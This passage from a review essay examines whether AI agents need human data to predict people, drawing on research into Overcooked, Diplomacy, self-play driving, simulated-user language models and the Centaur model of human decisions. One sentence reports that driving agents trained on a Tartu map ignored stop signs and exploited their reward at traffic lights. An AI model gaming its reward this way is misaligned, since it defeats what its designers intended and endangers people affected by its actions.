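An agent trained only with artificial partners predicted human movements better than chance. This is strong evidence against the claim that an AI needs human data, or needs to have played with people, to predict them at all. The agent also seems to have lacked experience of the human role in the more demanding sense, since nobody gave it human tastes or habits.

Zhang and colleagues' study doesn't show that an AI can do without practice in its partner's task position. The agents in the first stage controlled both cooks. They don't say which cook the new agent controlled in the second stage, but the layouts varied, so it probably practised a wide range of jobs. To test whether this practice was necessary, they would have needed an agent that had never done the partner's job, ideally in a kitchen like Forced Coordination, where the two cooks' jobs are completely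 different.

The forecasts were also very simple. Each covered a single step, and someone walking along a counter with an onion will usually take another step in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues show the accuracy in a graph but don't discuss how high it is or compare it with that of a model trained on human data. Beating chance may also be easy, because people often stand still in this game. A predictor that always predicted "stay" could probably do better than guessing evenly among the five movements.

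The forecasts were more accurate in games where the team scored more. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that skilled players are easier to predict, which is plausible. There are only a few efficient ways to get three onions into a pot, so a skilled person and a well-trained agent will often make the same move. Simulation should work best in cases like this. But the team could also have scored more because the agent predicted its partner well.

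Beginners are presumably harder to predict because they pause, change their minds and make mistakes that the task doesn't explain. The agent had trained with unskilled partners, but partly trained AI partners don't necessarily make the same mistakes as a person who has just learned the controls. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the network's summary captures a partner's broad skill but not the specific actions the partner intends. Knowing that a person is a beginner might help the agent decide which pot to fill, but it wouldn't tell the agent that she was about to fetch a tomato.

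### Partner models learned from people

Human data could supply such preferences, but a single clone tends to blend everybody's habits. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a generative model, which can produce many different partners. One part of the model summarises a player's style as 16 numbers, based on the record of a game. Another part uses those numbers and the player's past behaviour to predict the next action. After training, the researchers can choose new sets of numbers at random, and each set produces a new partner for the agent to practise with.

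The records can come from people or from artificial agents. Liang and colleagues have only a few dozen games between people, so they first train the model on records from artificial agents and then adjust it with the human games. They also calculate the human players' average style and choose new partners whose styles are close to it, so that the agent spends less time with partners unlike anyone it will meet.

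They tested nine agents with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in a new kitchen where the cooks could make either onion or tomato soup. The table gives the average scores for seven of the agents. The "diverse population" consists of artificial agents trained to behave differently from each other.

| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Two-soup kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
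| Generative model of that population | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| Diverse population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generative model of the diverse population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Clone of human players | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generative model of human players | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Generative model of the diverse population, adjusted with human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The clone-trained agent did much better than the fictitious co-play agent in both kitchens, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues had found. Liang and colleagues had more human data and built their fictitious co-play population from 8 separately trained agents instead of 32. The smaller population probably doesn't fully explain the reversal, since training with 8 agents had worked nearly as well as training with 32 in the earlier tests with a human proxy.

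In Counter Circuit, an agent trained with the diverse population did better than one trained with the clone of human players, but in the kitchen with two soups it did worse. This is probably because people had more ways to play there, and the artificial partners didn't cover all of them. In another population that Liang and colleagues tried, none of the agents had learned to use tomatoes. An agent trained with this population averaged only 27.1 points with people, and the generative model barely helped because it had no examples of tomato soup to learn from.

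However, even without any human data, the generative model of the diverse population did slightly better than the clone in the two-soup kitchen. Adjusting it with human games gave the highest scores in both kitchens, adding 10 points in Counter Circuit and about 5 in the two-soup kitchen. The smaller gain is not much more than the statistical uncertainty in the difference. A few dozen recorded games seem to have been a useful addition to varied artificial partners, though perhaps not an essential one. These are team scores, so they don't show whether the recordings made the agent better at predicting what people would do or only at recovering after they had done it.

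## Human data in Diplomacy and driving

Two cooks in Overcooked want to serve the same soup, but players of the board game Diplomacy and drivers on a road share goals only partly. Researchers have trained agents for both Diplomacy and driving without human data, then tested them alongside players or traffic with human habits. A Diplomacy agent that beat top players one-on-one was mediocre in a seven-player game. Driving agents trained by self-play have done much better, at least in simulation.

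### From two players to seven

Each Diplomacy player commands the armies and fleets of a European power. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, help an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they can propose an alliance only through their orders.

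Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a neural network on more than 150,000 human games, and most later agents also started from human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play alone. They first tested it against five highly ranked players, including the top-ranked player, in a two-player version of the game (France against Austria). DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73 per cent as France, the harder side.

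DORA could do this without knowing how people play because one player's gain was the other's loss. In such a game, self-play is meant to find an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. If the agent plays its half, wrongly predicting the opponent may make it miss a chance to win faster, but can't bring its average score below what the equilibrium guarantees. DORA only approximated an equilibrium, and an artificial opponent trained specifically to exploit it won more than 85 per cent of their games. The human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked, didn't find those weaknesses.

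The guarantee doesn't hold with seven players. Suppose England and France both want to drive a German army out of Belgium, and neither can do it alone. England can attack with French support, or France can attack with English support. Either plan works, but the German army stays if both countries attack or both support. This is the same problem as in the corridor, except that a third party benefits when the other two fail to coordinate. A support order has to match the attack exactly, so an agent whose habits differ from its neighbours' will waste many of its moves.

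Bakhtin and colleagues tested this by putting one agent among six copies of another. If all seven play equally well, each should average one seventh of the points, or 14.3 per cent. A single DORA scored 11.0 per cent among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human data, while a single SearchBot scored only 1.1 per cent among six DORAs. DORA was therefore very strong when most of the players were DORAs, but slightly below average when the rest were SearchBots. Two separately trained versions of DORA also did badly among each other's copies, scoring 7.5 and 3.2 per cent, just as self-play agents do with each other in Hanabi.

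DORA had practised every role in Diplomacy by playing as all seven powers. Yet Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that it correctly predicted only 29.1 per cent of the orders people gave their units. That is still far better than random guessing, since a unit has 26 valid orders on average. Playing every role apparently taught DORA which orders make sense, but not which of those people prefer.

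### Winning while staying close to people

Starting from human data helps, but the benefit can fade. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent by self-play, starting from networks that had learned from human games. More practice with copies of itself made it a worse partner for agents with human habits. Its score among six SearchBots fell from 36.3 per cent after 50,000 updates to 28.4 per cent after 300,000.

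Jacob and colleagues worked with networks trained only on human games, and used a penalty to keep the agent close to human play while it planned its moves. They first trained a policy τ to imitate people, then had the agent look for a policy π that maximises

*U*(π) = *u*(π) − *λ* D<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ τ)

Here *u*(π) is the agent's expected score, given what the other players do. D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from τ:

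D<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(*a*) log [π(*a*) / τ(*a*)]

It is zero when the two policies are identical, and large when the agent often chooses actions that people rarely choose. The weight *λ* sets how much this matters. If *Q*(*a*) is the agent's estimate of what action *a* will score, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*) / *λ*)

Suppose that in some position people support a neighbour 80 per cent of the time and attack alone 20 per cent of the time. The agent estimates that supporting will earn it 20 per cent of the points and attacking alone 30 per cent. Its behaviour then depends on *λ* as follows:

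| *λ* | Chance that it attacks alone | Expected share of points | Chance that it chooses as a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | 20% | 22.0% | 68% |
| 1 | 22% | 22.2% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 24.0% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 65% | 26.5% | 41% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | 30.0% | 20% |

The larger the weight, the more the agent imitates people rather than pursuing points. But if the two actions had equal estimated scores, the agent would support 80 per cent of the time at any weight above zero. Even a tiny penalty therefore steers the agent towards the human convention when several are equally good, with almost no loss of points, whereas plain self-play would settle on one of them by chance.

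The expected scores in the table are also only the agent's estimates. If attacking alone looks good because the agent wrongly assumes that its neighbour won't retaliate, it will score more by staying closer to human play. This may be why Jacob and colleagues found that a small penalty, which they call regularisation, improved both the agent's score and its predictions of human orders. Against six imitators, an agent with *λ* = 0.001 scored about 5 per cent higher than one without the penalty and predicted human orders better. With *λ* = 0.1, the agent predicted people about as well as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much.

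In chess, adding planning to an imitation policy improved its predictions of human moves. A model trained on the games of fairly strong players chose the same move as they did 53.2 per cent of the time, and 54.3 per cent when it also searched ahead. The gain is small but well outside the margin of error, and planning helped more in predicting stronger players. This fits a hybrid of theory and simulation, in which stored knowledge about people supplies the likely moves and the predictor's own planning helps to choose between them. In Diplomacy, planning made the agent stronger, but its predictions were not clearly better than the imitation policy's.

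### A tournament with people

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained an agent called Diplodocus, using the penalty throughout self-play. One version became considerably stronger during training while still predicting human moves well, whereas agents trained without the penalty drifted away from human play. Diplodocus models the other players as varying in how closely they follow human habits, so it samples a different *λ* for each of them when predicting their moves. After the opening turn, it chooses its own moves with a very small *λ*, so it can predict human-like play from others without having to play that way itself.

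The researchers entered two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. The other agents were DORA and BRBot, which was trained as an approximate best response to the human imitator. Each agent played 50 games. Every game had one agent and six people, who knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was. The ranks below cover the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games, and account for the strength of their opponents.

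| Agent | Use of human data | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty during self-play | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty during self-play | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained against an imitator | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

If DORA took 13 per cent of the points, its six opponents averaged 14.5 per cent each, so it was close to an average player in its games. But it had beaten some of the best players in the world at the two-player version, and agents that used human data scored about twice as much as it did. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best human players.

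Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. One thought that DORA "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do". When it played Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack, and it didn't allow for players who wanted revenge more than points. This looks like an egocentric error. All three experts named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. But they disagreed about which version, with one calling Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another "very weak". Each expert saw only seven games per agent.

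### Drivers that learned from their own traffic

Researchers at Apple made the best-known attempt to teach an AI to drive without human data. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called Gigaflow, in which one neural network controls up to 150 road users on a shared map. Over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, the network learned to merge, turn across oncoming traffic and get out of traffic jams.

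The simulator rewarded each road user for reaching its destination, avoiding collisions and staying aligned with its lane, and penalized it for running red lights or stop signs and for driving jerkily. Ordinary self-play uses identical copies, but here the simulator weighted these rewards and penalties differently for each road user, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. No road user could see another's weights or destination. The network therefore had to cope with varied partners, as the later Overcooked agents did.

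Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the network on three driving benchmarks without further training, and it outperformed the best earlier system on each. In one of them, Waymax, it collided 187 times in 44,097 scenes taken from real traffic, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five of the collisions. The network also scored 0.62 on a test of how closely simulated traffic matches recorded human driving, better than several models trained on such recordings.

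These results are impressive, but they are weaker evidence about people than they seem, because the agent was driving among cars controlled by simple programs. In Waymax, those cars follow the routes of real drivers, but a formula for keeping a safe distance controls them. In another benchmark, nuPlan, similar formulas steer the cars along the centre of their lanes. The researchers also did not measure how well the agent predicted what a particular driver would do next.

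Later attempts have struggled to repeat this success by scale alone. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested planners trained by self-play for 100 billion steps, and found that more training did not close the gap between how well they drove with copies of themselves and how well they drove among cars controlled by a formula. It recommends Gigaflow's method of varying the rewards. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), agents trained with ideas from Gigaflow on a map of Tartu, Estonia, did worse than Gigaflow's agent on two benchmarks, partly because they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. A stranger may make room for an agent less reliably than a copy that shares its policy.

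### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, brought the Diplomacy method to driving. The reward was deliberately simple, with one point for reaching the destination and no rules about lanes or distance. A simulated car that crashed or left the road dropped out of the scene. They trained an imitator on only 30 minutes of human driving and penalised the self-play agent for departing from it. They swapped the two policies in the divergence used for Diplomacy, so the penalty is mainly for ruling out actions that people take.

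They then tested agents in 10,000 new scenes, first with the agent's policy controlling every car and then with one car among replayed recordings of human drivers:

| Agent | Collisions with copies | Collisions with replayed drivers | Destination reached among replayed drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |
| Imitator alone | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |

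Human data roughly halved the collisions with replayed drivers. The imitator collided about as rarely but often failed to reach its destination, much as the clone in Hanabi predicted people well but played badly. After watching 50 scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky attributed the improvement partly to the regularised agent driving more like the people in the recordings, which they think helped it anticipate them, and partly to its keeping a greater distance from other cars. That distance makes wrong predictions less dangerous, so the lower collision rate isn't purely a result of better prediction.

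A replayed driver can't brake or swerve in response to the agent, so it will hit a car that a real person would have avoided. The collision rates are therefore probably too high for every agent. They may also exaggerate the benefit of human data, since an agent that drives exactly as the recorded driver did never needs the replayed traffic to react differently.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the idea with 20 billion steps of self-play and a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. Adding thirty minutes of human driving data reduced collisions that were the agent's fault from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent of scenes with replayed traffic. Sixty times as much human data brought no further improvement. An imitation method trained on 52 days of human driving, with hardly any practice, had a higher rate of 1.6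 per cent.

But plain self-play had improved even more. Its total collision rate with replayed traffic was now 2.7 per cent, about a tenth of the rate in 2024. The simulator and rewards had changed too, so we can't attribute the whole difference to longer training. Still, much of what looked like a lack of human conventions in the earlier agents may have been poor driving. Adding the half-hour of human data made the agent leave the road more often, in 1.4 per cent of scenes instead of 0.6. It completed 96.8 per cent of trips safely with the data and 96.7 per cent without.

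### What a road settles in advance

Driving probably needs less human data than Diplomacy because less of it depends on convention. A car can't move sideways or stop instantly, a crash is bad for everyone involved, and the map shows which way each lane runs. In Diplomacy, the rules don't favour an English attack with French support over a French attack with English support, and the value of either depends on what the other players expect.

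Some conventions follow from the situation, like the habit of playing a card after a colour hint in Hanabi. In Gigaflow's traffic jams, cars from two lanes learned to merge alternately, although nobody had shown them how people do it. Other conventions are arbitrary. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a junction with four stop signs, where a self-driving car has to follow the local custom about who goes first rather than its own solution.

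Average scores can hide coordination failures because most driving involves little coordination. In Cornelisse and Vinitsky's recordings, more than 70 per cent of drivers never crossed another vehicle's path. When paths did cross, the plain self-play agent collided 40 to 65 per cent of the time, while the regularised agent's collision rate hardly rose.

The two fields also test their agents differently. The Diplomacy agents played with people, who could form alliances, adapt and take revenge, while the driving agents drove only among simulated cars that followed formulas or replayed recordings. Human data might look more valuable if the driving agents had to negotiate a narrow street with a real driver.

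Gigaflow's self-play network controls pedestrians and cyclists as well as cars, so it has experience of acting in the pedestrian's role. But *SHRED* (2026) notes that all of Gigaflow's road users move according to the same simplified vehicle model and choose their destinations in the same way. The network's experience as a pedestrian is therefore of moving like a small car. *SHRED* instead gives each type of road user its own way of moving, rewards and goals. This is closer to acting with human limits, although the simulated pedestrians have only the human habits that the designers build in.

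Designers can also build in human habits through the reward. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used no recordings of people for Gigaflow, but they did use human knowledge, since the reward penalizes running a red light, which is a rule people made. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned reward terms in Gigaflow and warn that without such terms, an agent that only has to arrive safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

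A rule describes what drivers are supposed to do, but the designer has to think of it and express it so that the agent can't satisfy it by a trick. The Tartu agents ignored stop signs and found ways to exploit the reward at traffic lights. Recordings include habits that nobody thought to write down, but also people's mistakes. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that penalizing an agent for departing from the recordings ties it to the driving that somebody happened to record, when self-play could have explored beyond it. Still, for a designer with a simulator and half an hour of recordings, the penalty is much less work than tuning nine rewards.

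## Language models as predictors of people

Language models learn from far more human data than any of the driving or Diplomacy agents. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to give a higher probability to each word that comes next in a passage of text. The passages include interviews, forum arguments and plays, so the model practises predicting everybody in a conversation. Developers usually turn the resulting base model into an assistant by training it on good replies to users and rewarding the replies that human raters prefer. This later training mainly covers the assistant's side of the conversation.

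Pretraining is essentially behaviour cloning on an enormous scale. It gives a model records of what people did in the user's position, but very little that would count as experience of the role. When a model predicts a customer's next word, it always receives the customer's real earlier words, and its guess has no effect on the conversation. It also has none of the limits that shape what customers write. People send short, vague messages partly because typing takes effort. A model can produce a complete message as easily as a short one, so it can learn to be brief only by imitating the brief messages in the records.

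### Training a model to write the user's turns

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained models to write the user's side of a conversation instead. They used 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and ChatGPT. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a general summary of what each user wanted. Given this summary and the conversation so far, base models were trained to write the user's next message and to recognise when the user would stop. The larger model was called UserLM-8b. For comparison, the researchers told ordinary assistants to act as users and gave them detailed instructions to spread information over several messages and make occasional typing errors.

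One measure was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the words people really wrote:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log P(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> | all earlier words))

Here *N* is the number of tokens, the words or word fragments that models process. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On a separate set of conversations, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.42, compared with 36.29 for a Llama assistant of the same size.

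Six further measures compared the messages that the models wrote themselves:

| Measure | GPT-4o acting as a user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in first messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Words copied from the summary | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending the conversation when the user did (100 is perfect) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Likelihood of human authorship, according to a detector | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
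| Staying in the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
| Keeping to the original request | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

To test whether a model stays in role as a simulated user, the model asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question about 61 per cent of the time.

Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants make worse simulated users, but their evidence is mixed. A small Llama assistant predicted users' words better than a larger one, with a perplexity of 20.80 against 36.29, but the two came from different versions of Llama. The researchers also state that GPT-4o beat its smaller version on only two of the six measures, and that the larger Llama beat the smaller on only one. Their published figures show three wins in both cases, although two of the larger Llama's were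 tiny. These results suggest a weaker conclusion, that making an assistant bigger doesn't reliably make it a better simulated user. UserLM-8b, by contrast, beat its smaller version on all six.

An assistant's score also depended on which model simulated the user. As the assistant on 65 mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6 per cent when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic. But UserLM-8b often added demands that weren't part of the task, and no real people attempted these tasks with GPT-4o, so 57.4 per cent could just as well be too low.

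### Simulated users compared with real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 adults play airline and shop customers in 165 tasks, with an AI agent providing the customer service. They then had 31 language models play the customers. Their index, from 0 to 100, combined how customers wrote, how much they revealed at once, how they asked for clarification, how they reacted to problems, how often the agent succeeded and how customers rated it afterwards.

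The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Models were generally too polite and too helpful. For example, 29 per cent of people's messages were short, but only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's were. The simulated customers made the agent's job easier, and it succeeded with up to 77.8 per cent of them, compared with 63.6 per cent of the human customers.

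UserLM-8b scored 62.0, below GPT-4o's 71.2. It sometimes introduced itself at the start as a customer service agent, and it included nearly twice as many names, order numbers and similar details per message as people did. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to UserLM-8b's difficulty following complicated instructions. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o scored lower with UserLM-8b in the earlier study simply because UserLM-8b was more realistic.

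More recent assistants are somewhat closer to people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulated users with real users of ChatGPT. It grouped conversations by user behaviour and measured how much the mix of behaviours differed, with zero meaning no difference. For coding conversations, the difference was about 0.25 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.43 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.03 between two groups of real users. Writing tasks were harder to simulate, with differences of 0.48 for GPT-5.4 and 0.02 between groups of real users. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced terse, commanding messages and added far more greetings and thanks than real users did. UserLM-8b was the closest to people on writing tasks, at 0.41, but its training conversations overlapped with the test data.

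In this comparison, the strongest assistants were among the best simulated users, and GPT-5.4 did better than its two smaller versions. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that more capable GPT models behaved more like real customers, though this pattern didn't hold reliably in other model families. Better assistants therefore don't seem to make worse simulated users as a rule.

A model can also reproduce the habits of a population without being able to predict what a particular person will do next. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tests this more directly by having models predict a person's behaviour in one economic game from their behaviour in others. The average error was 25.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 27.9 for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. Some of this error may be unavoidable, since people don't always choose consistently, but general ability seems to have helped very little.

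### Predicting a partner without using the prediction

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) studied how models use their predictions. GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older models played simple games with each other for ten rounds at a time. GPT-4, the best of them, scored 87 per cent of the maximum in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players do well by pursuing their own interest, and 80 per cent in a family of games that includes the Battle of the Sexes, where players have to coordinate.

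In the Battle of the Sexes, two players score only if they choose the same option. The player who prefers that option gets 10 points and the other gets 7. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played ten rounds with a simple program that alternated between the options, it kept choosing its own favourite. It therefore matched its partner in five rounds and earned 50 points, while taking turns would have earned it 85.

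GPT-4 had detected the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next choice, it was right from the fifth round onwards. When they presented the same game as one between two other players, it was right from the third round. GPT-4 was therefore like the robot whose steering didn't use its forecasts. The difference between the two tests suggests that taking part in the game made prediction harder for GPT-4, although both tests used a single, very regular pattern.

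When Akata and colleagues then told GPT-4 to predict the other player before choosing, it began to take turns from the fifth round. They also had 195 people play against either ordinary GPT-4 or the version that predicted first. In the Battle of the Sexes, people who played against the predicting version coordinated more often and scored about 0.7 points more on average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly but people's scores didn't reliably change.

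Predicting first seems to have made GPT-4 use information it already had. But the instruction also made it consider the possible outcomes before acting, and the experiment didn't include a version that reasoned for just as long about something other than its partner. Many newer models reason at length before answering, so they may not need the instruction. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models as a group are more inclined to cooperate than people are. This could lead to a different kind of mistake if a model predicts that people will cooperate as readily as it does.

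### Expecting people to be too rational

In psychology experiments, many people choose a certain 3 points over an 80 per cent chance of 4, although the gamble is worth more on average (3.2 points). *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and other models with a large collection of human decisions. The models predicted that people would choose more rationally than they did.

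The models were much more like people when they had to infer what somebody wanted from a choice they had made, because people, like the models, assume others are rational. As with the moving dots in Baker and colleagues' mazes, a model can agree with human onlookers and still be wrong.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested whether training a model as an assistant contributes to such errors. They used 120 pairs of models, each a base model and an assistant from the same developer. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in repeated games of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, and in the games that Akata and colleagues' participants played. For each decision, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each possible answer, such as "accept" or "reject".

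Base models' predictions correlated better with the human decisions in 213 comparisons, and assistants' predictions in 22. The result was similar when both models received identical instructions and when the instructions explicitly asked what a person would do. But assistants predicted people better in games played only once, by 57 comparisons to 14, and in choices between lotteries, by 62 to 28. Even within the bargaining games, assistants did better in the first round, by 61 to 32, while base models did better in later rounds, by 82 to 4.

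Shapira and colleagues explain this by the difference between how people ought to behave and how they do. Raters tend to approve of fair, cooperative answers, whereas people who have played together for several rounds may bluff or take revenge. In theory, the best policy under this kind of training follows the same formula as the one that kept Diplomacy agents close to human play, with the base model in place of the human imitator and raters' approval in place of the expected score. For example, a base model might correctly give retaliation a probability of 40 per cent and cooperation 60 per cent. If raters give cooperation one point and retaliation none, and the weight *λ* is 0.5, training reduces the probability of retaliation to 8 per cent. A model that then predicted other people's behaviour from its own inclinations would badly underestimate how often they retaliate.

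In games played once, the assistants' forecasts were closer than the base models' to the game-theoretic equilibrium. People's choices in those games were also fairly close to it, so the assistants' bias towards rational play helped them predict those choices. The bias noted earlier therefore isn't always a disadvantage, even if it produces errors in some choices.

The size of the difference is uncertain because the 235 comparisons aren't independent, and 97 of them come from a single family of models, Qwen. The assistants also had no chance to reason before answering. Assistants that think about a partner's history first, as current ones often do, might forecast repeated games much better.

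Research on more recent models is mostly about the models' own choices. According to *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering usually choose whatever maximises their expected gain unless instructed otherwise. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a more mixed pattern in economic and financial decisions. More advanced models gave more human-like answers about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs, where people make mistakes. A model that predicts people by simulation would carry these tendencies into its forecasts, but one that uses stored knowledge about people need not. The rationality bias therefore probably persists in some current models and tasks, but there is little evidence from their actual forecasts.

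### Centaur and its critics

Researchers can train a language model on people's decisions instead of relying on what it has picked up about human habits from general text. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They used Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They described each experiment in words and trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict the participants' responses, producing a model called Centaur. They left the original model unchanged and trained a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15 per cent of its size.

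They trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that weren't in the collection. The table gives the average prediction loss, for which lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Model designed by psychologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
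| Slot machines, with three to choose from | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A loss of 0.44 means giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, and a loss of 0.58 means about 56 per cent. Centaur beat the psychologists' specialised models in all but one of the experiments that allowed a comparison. The improvement extended to logical reasoning, even though Binz and colleagues had deliberately left such problems out of the training data.

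In another experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of either a person or an artificial agent in economic games. It was right 64 per cent of the time about people and 35 per cent about the artificial agents, much as human participants had been. This is consistent with Centaur having learned something specific to people, and not just how to choose well in these games.

The main criticism is that Centaur may predict choices without understanding the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from the four tasks on which it had done best. It still outperformed the specialised models on all four, even when they replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J", which it should have obeyed if it was following instructions. On two of the tasks, it outperformed the specialised models when given only the person's earlier choices,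 with no description of the options. Liu and Ding suggest that it uses simple patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses.

This is a strong objection to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind, but a weaker one to using it as a predictor. If a plate-fetcher nearly always takes the left-hand path after taking it twice, a cook can reasonably use that fact without knowing why. Centaur also did significantly better with the correct instructions than without them, so it wasn't relying only on patterns in the responses. But such patterns don't help predict a person's first choice, and they may mislead a predictor when the task changes.

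Other critics object that Centaur lacks human limits. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that simple changes to an experiment can make the model behave in ways no person would, because nothing in it imposes these limits. Centaur has records of people who forget things but has never had to work with a human memory itself, so it can predict forgetting only in situations sufficiently like the recorded ones.

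Predicting one choice at a time is also easier than simulating a participant throughout an experiment. When Centaur predicts a choice, it is given the person's actual earlier choices, so its mistakes don't accumulate. Binz and colleagues had Centaur generate whole sequences of choices in three experiments, and these resembled human behaviour. However, Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, concluded that Centaur is a significant step towards predicting people but not yet a reliable substitute for human participants.

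### Are records of the role enough?

Centaur and UserLM-8b are good evidence that an AI can learn to predict people from records alone. Neither has held a human role under human conditions, but Centaur predicts new participants better than models that psychologists designed for the purpose. Role experience is therefore not strictly necessary for predicting people in such tasks. These results don't show that records are enough for every task, because most of Psych-101 concerns individual learning and decision-making, where the person isn't also trying to predict the AI.

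The other possibility is that training a model to play the assistant makes it worse at predicting the user. Shapira and colleagues' results support this for repeated games. Naous and colleagues also found evidence for it when they trained user models from different starting points. Models that began as assistants predicted users less well than models that began as base models, and the larger assistant was a worse starting point than the smaller one.

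However, before any of this extra training, Naous and colleagues' base models were worse than the assistants at predicting what users would write. On the separate set of conversations, the larger base model had a perplexity of 40.86, compared with 36.29 for the assistant, and the gap between the smaller models was wider. The base models may have been unfamiliar with the chat format, but even so, training as an assistant didn't always make prediction worse.

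The most plausible explanation is that assistant training changes a model's behaviour more than its knowledge. If training had erased the knowledge, assistants should also have lost to base models on games played once. GPT-4 had also recognised that its partner was alternating before it began to take turns itself. An assistant makes an egocentric error when it assumes a customer will be as patient and well organised as it is, and more practice as an assistant could make that error worse. The assistant may be able to correct much of the error by using what it learned about customers in pretraining.

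Results from these models can't show how well an AI trained without human data would predict people. Llama's loss of 0.58 before the extra training isn't a baseline for such an AI, because Llama had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Comparing base models with assistants doesn't provide a baseline either, since both began with the same pretraining. If a model correctly predicts that a diner will complain about cold soup, the prediction may come from reasoning about the diner's situation or from thousands of similar complaints in the training data.

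Removing the chat records wouldn't solve the problem, because novels, recipes and restaurant reviews also describe what diners do. A model trained without any human writing couldn't read the task's instructions. An agent for this test would have to learn in some other way, as the self-play cooks and drivers did.

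## How people predict an AI partner

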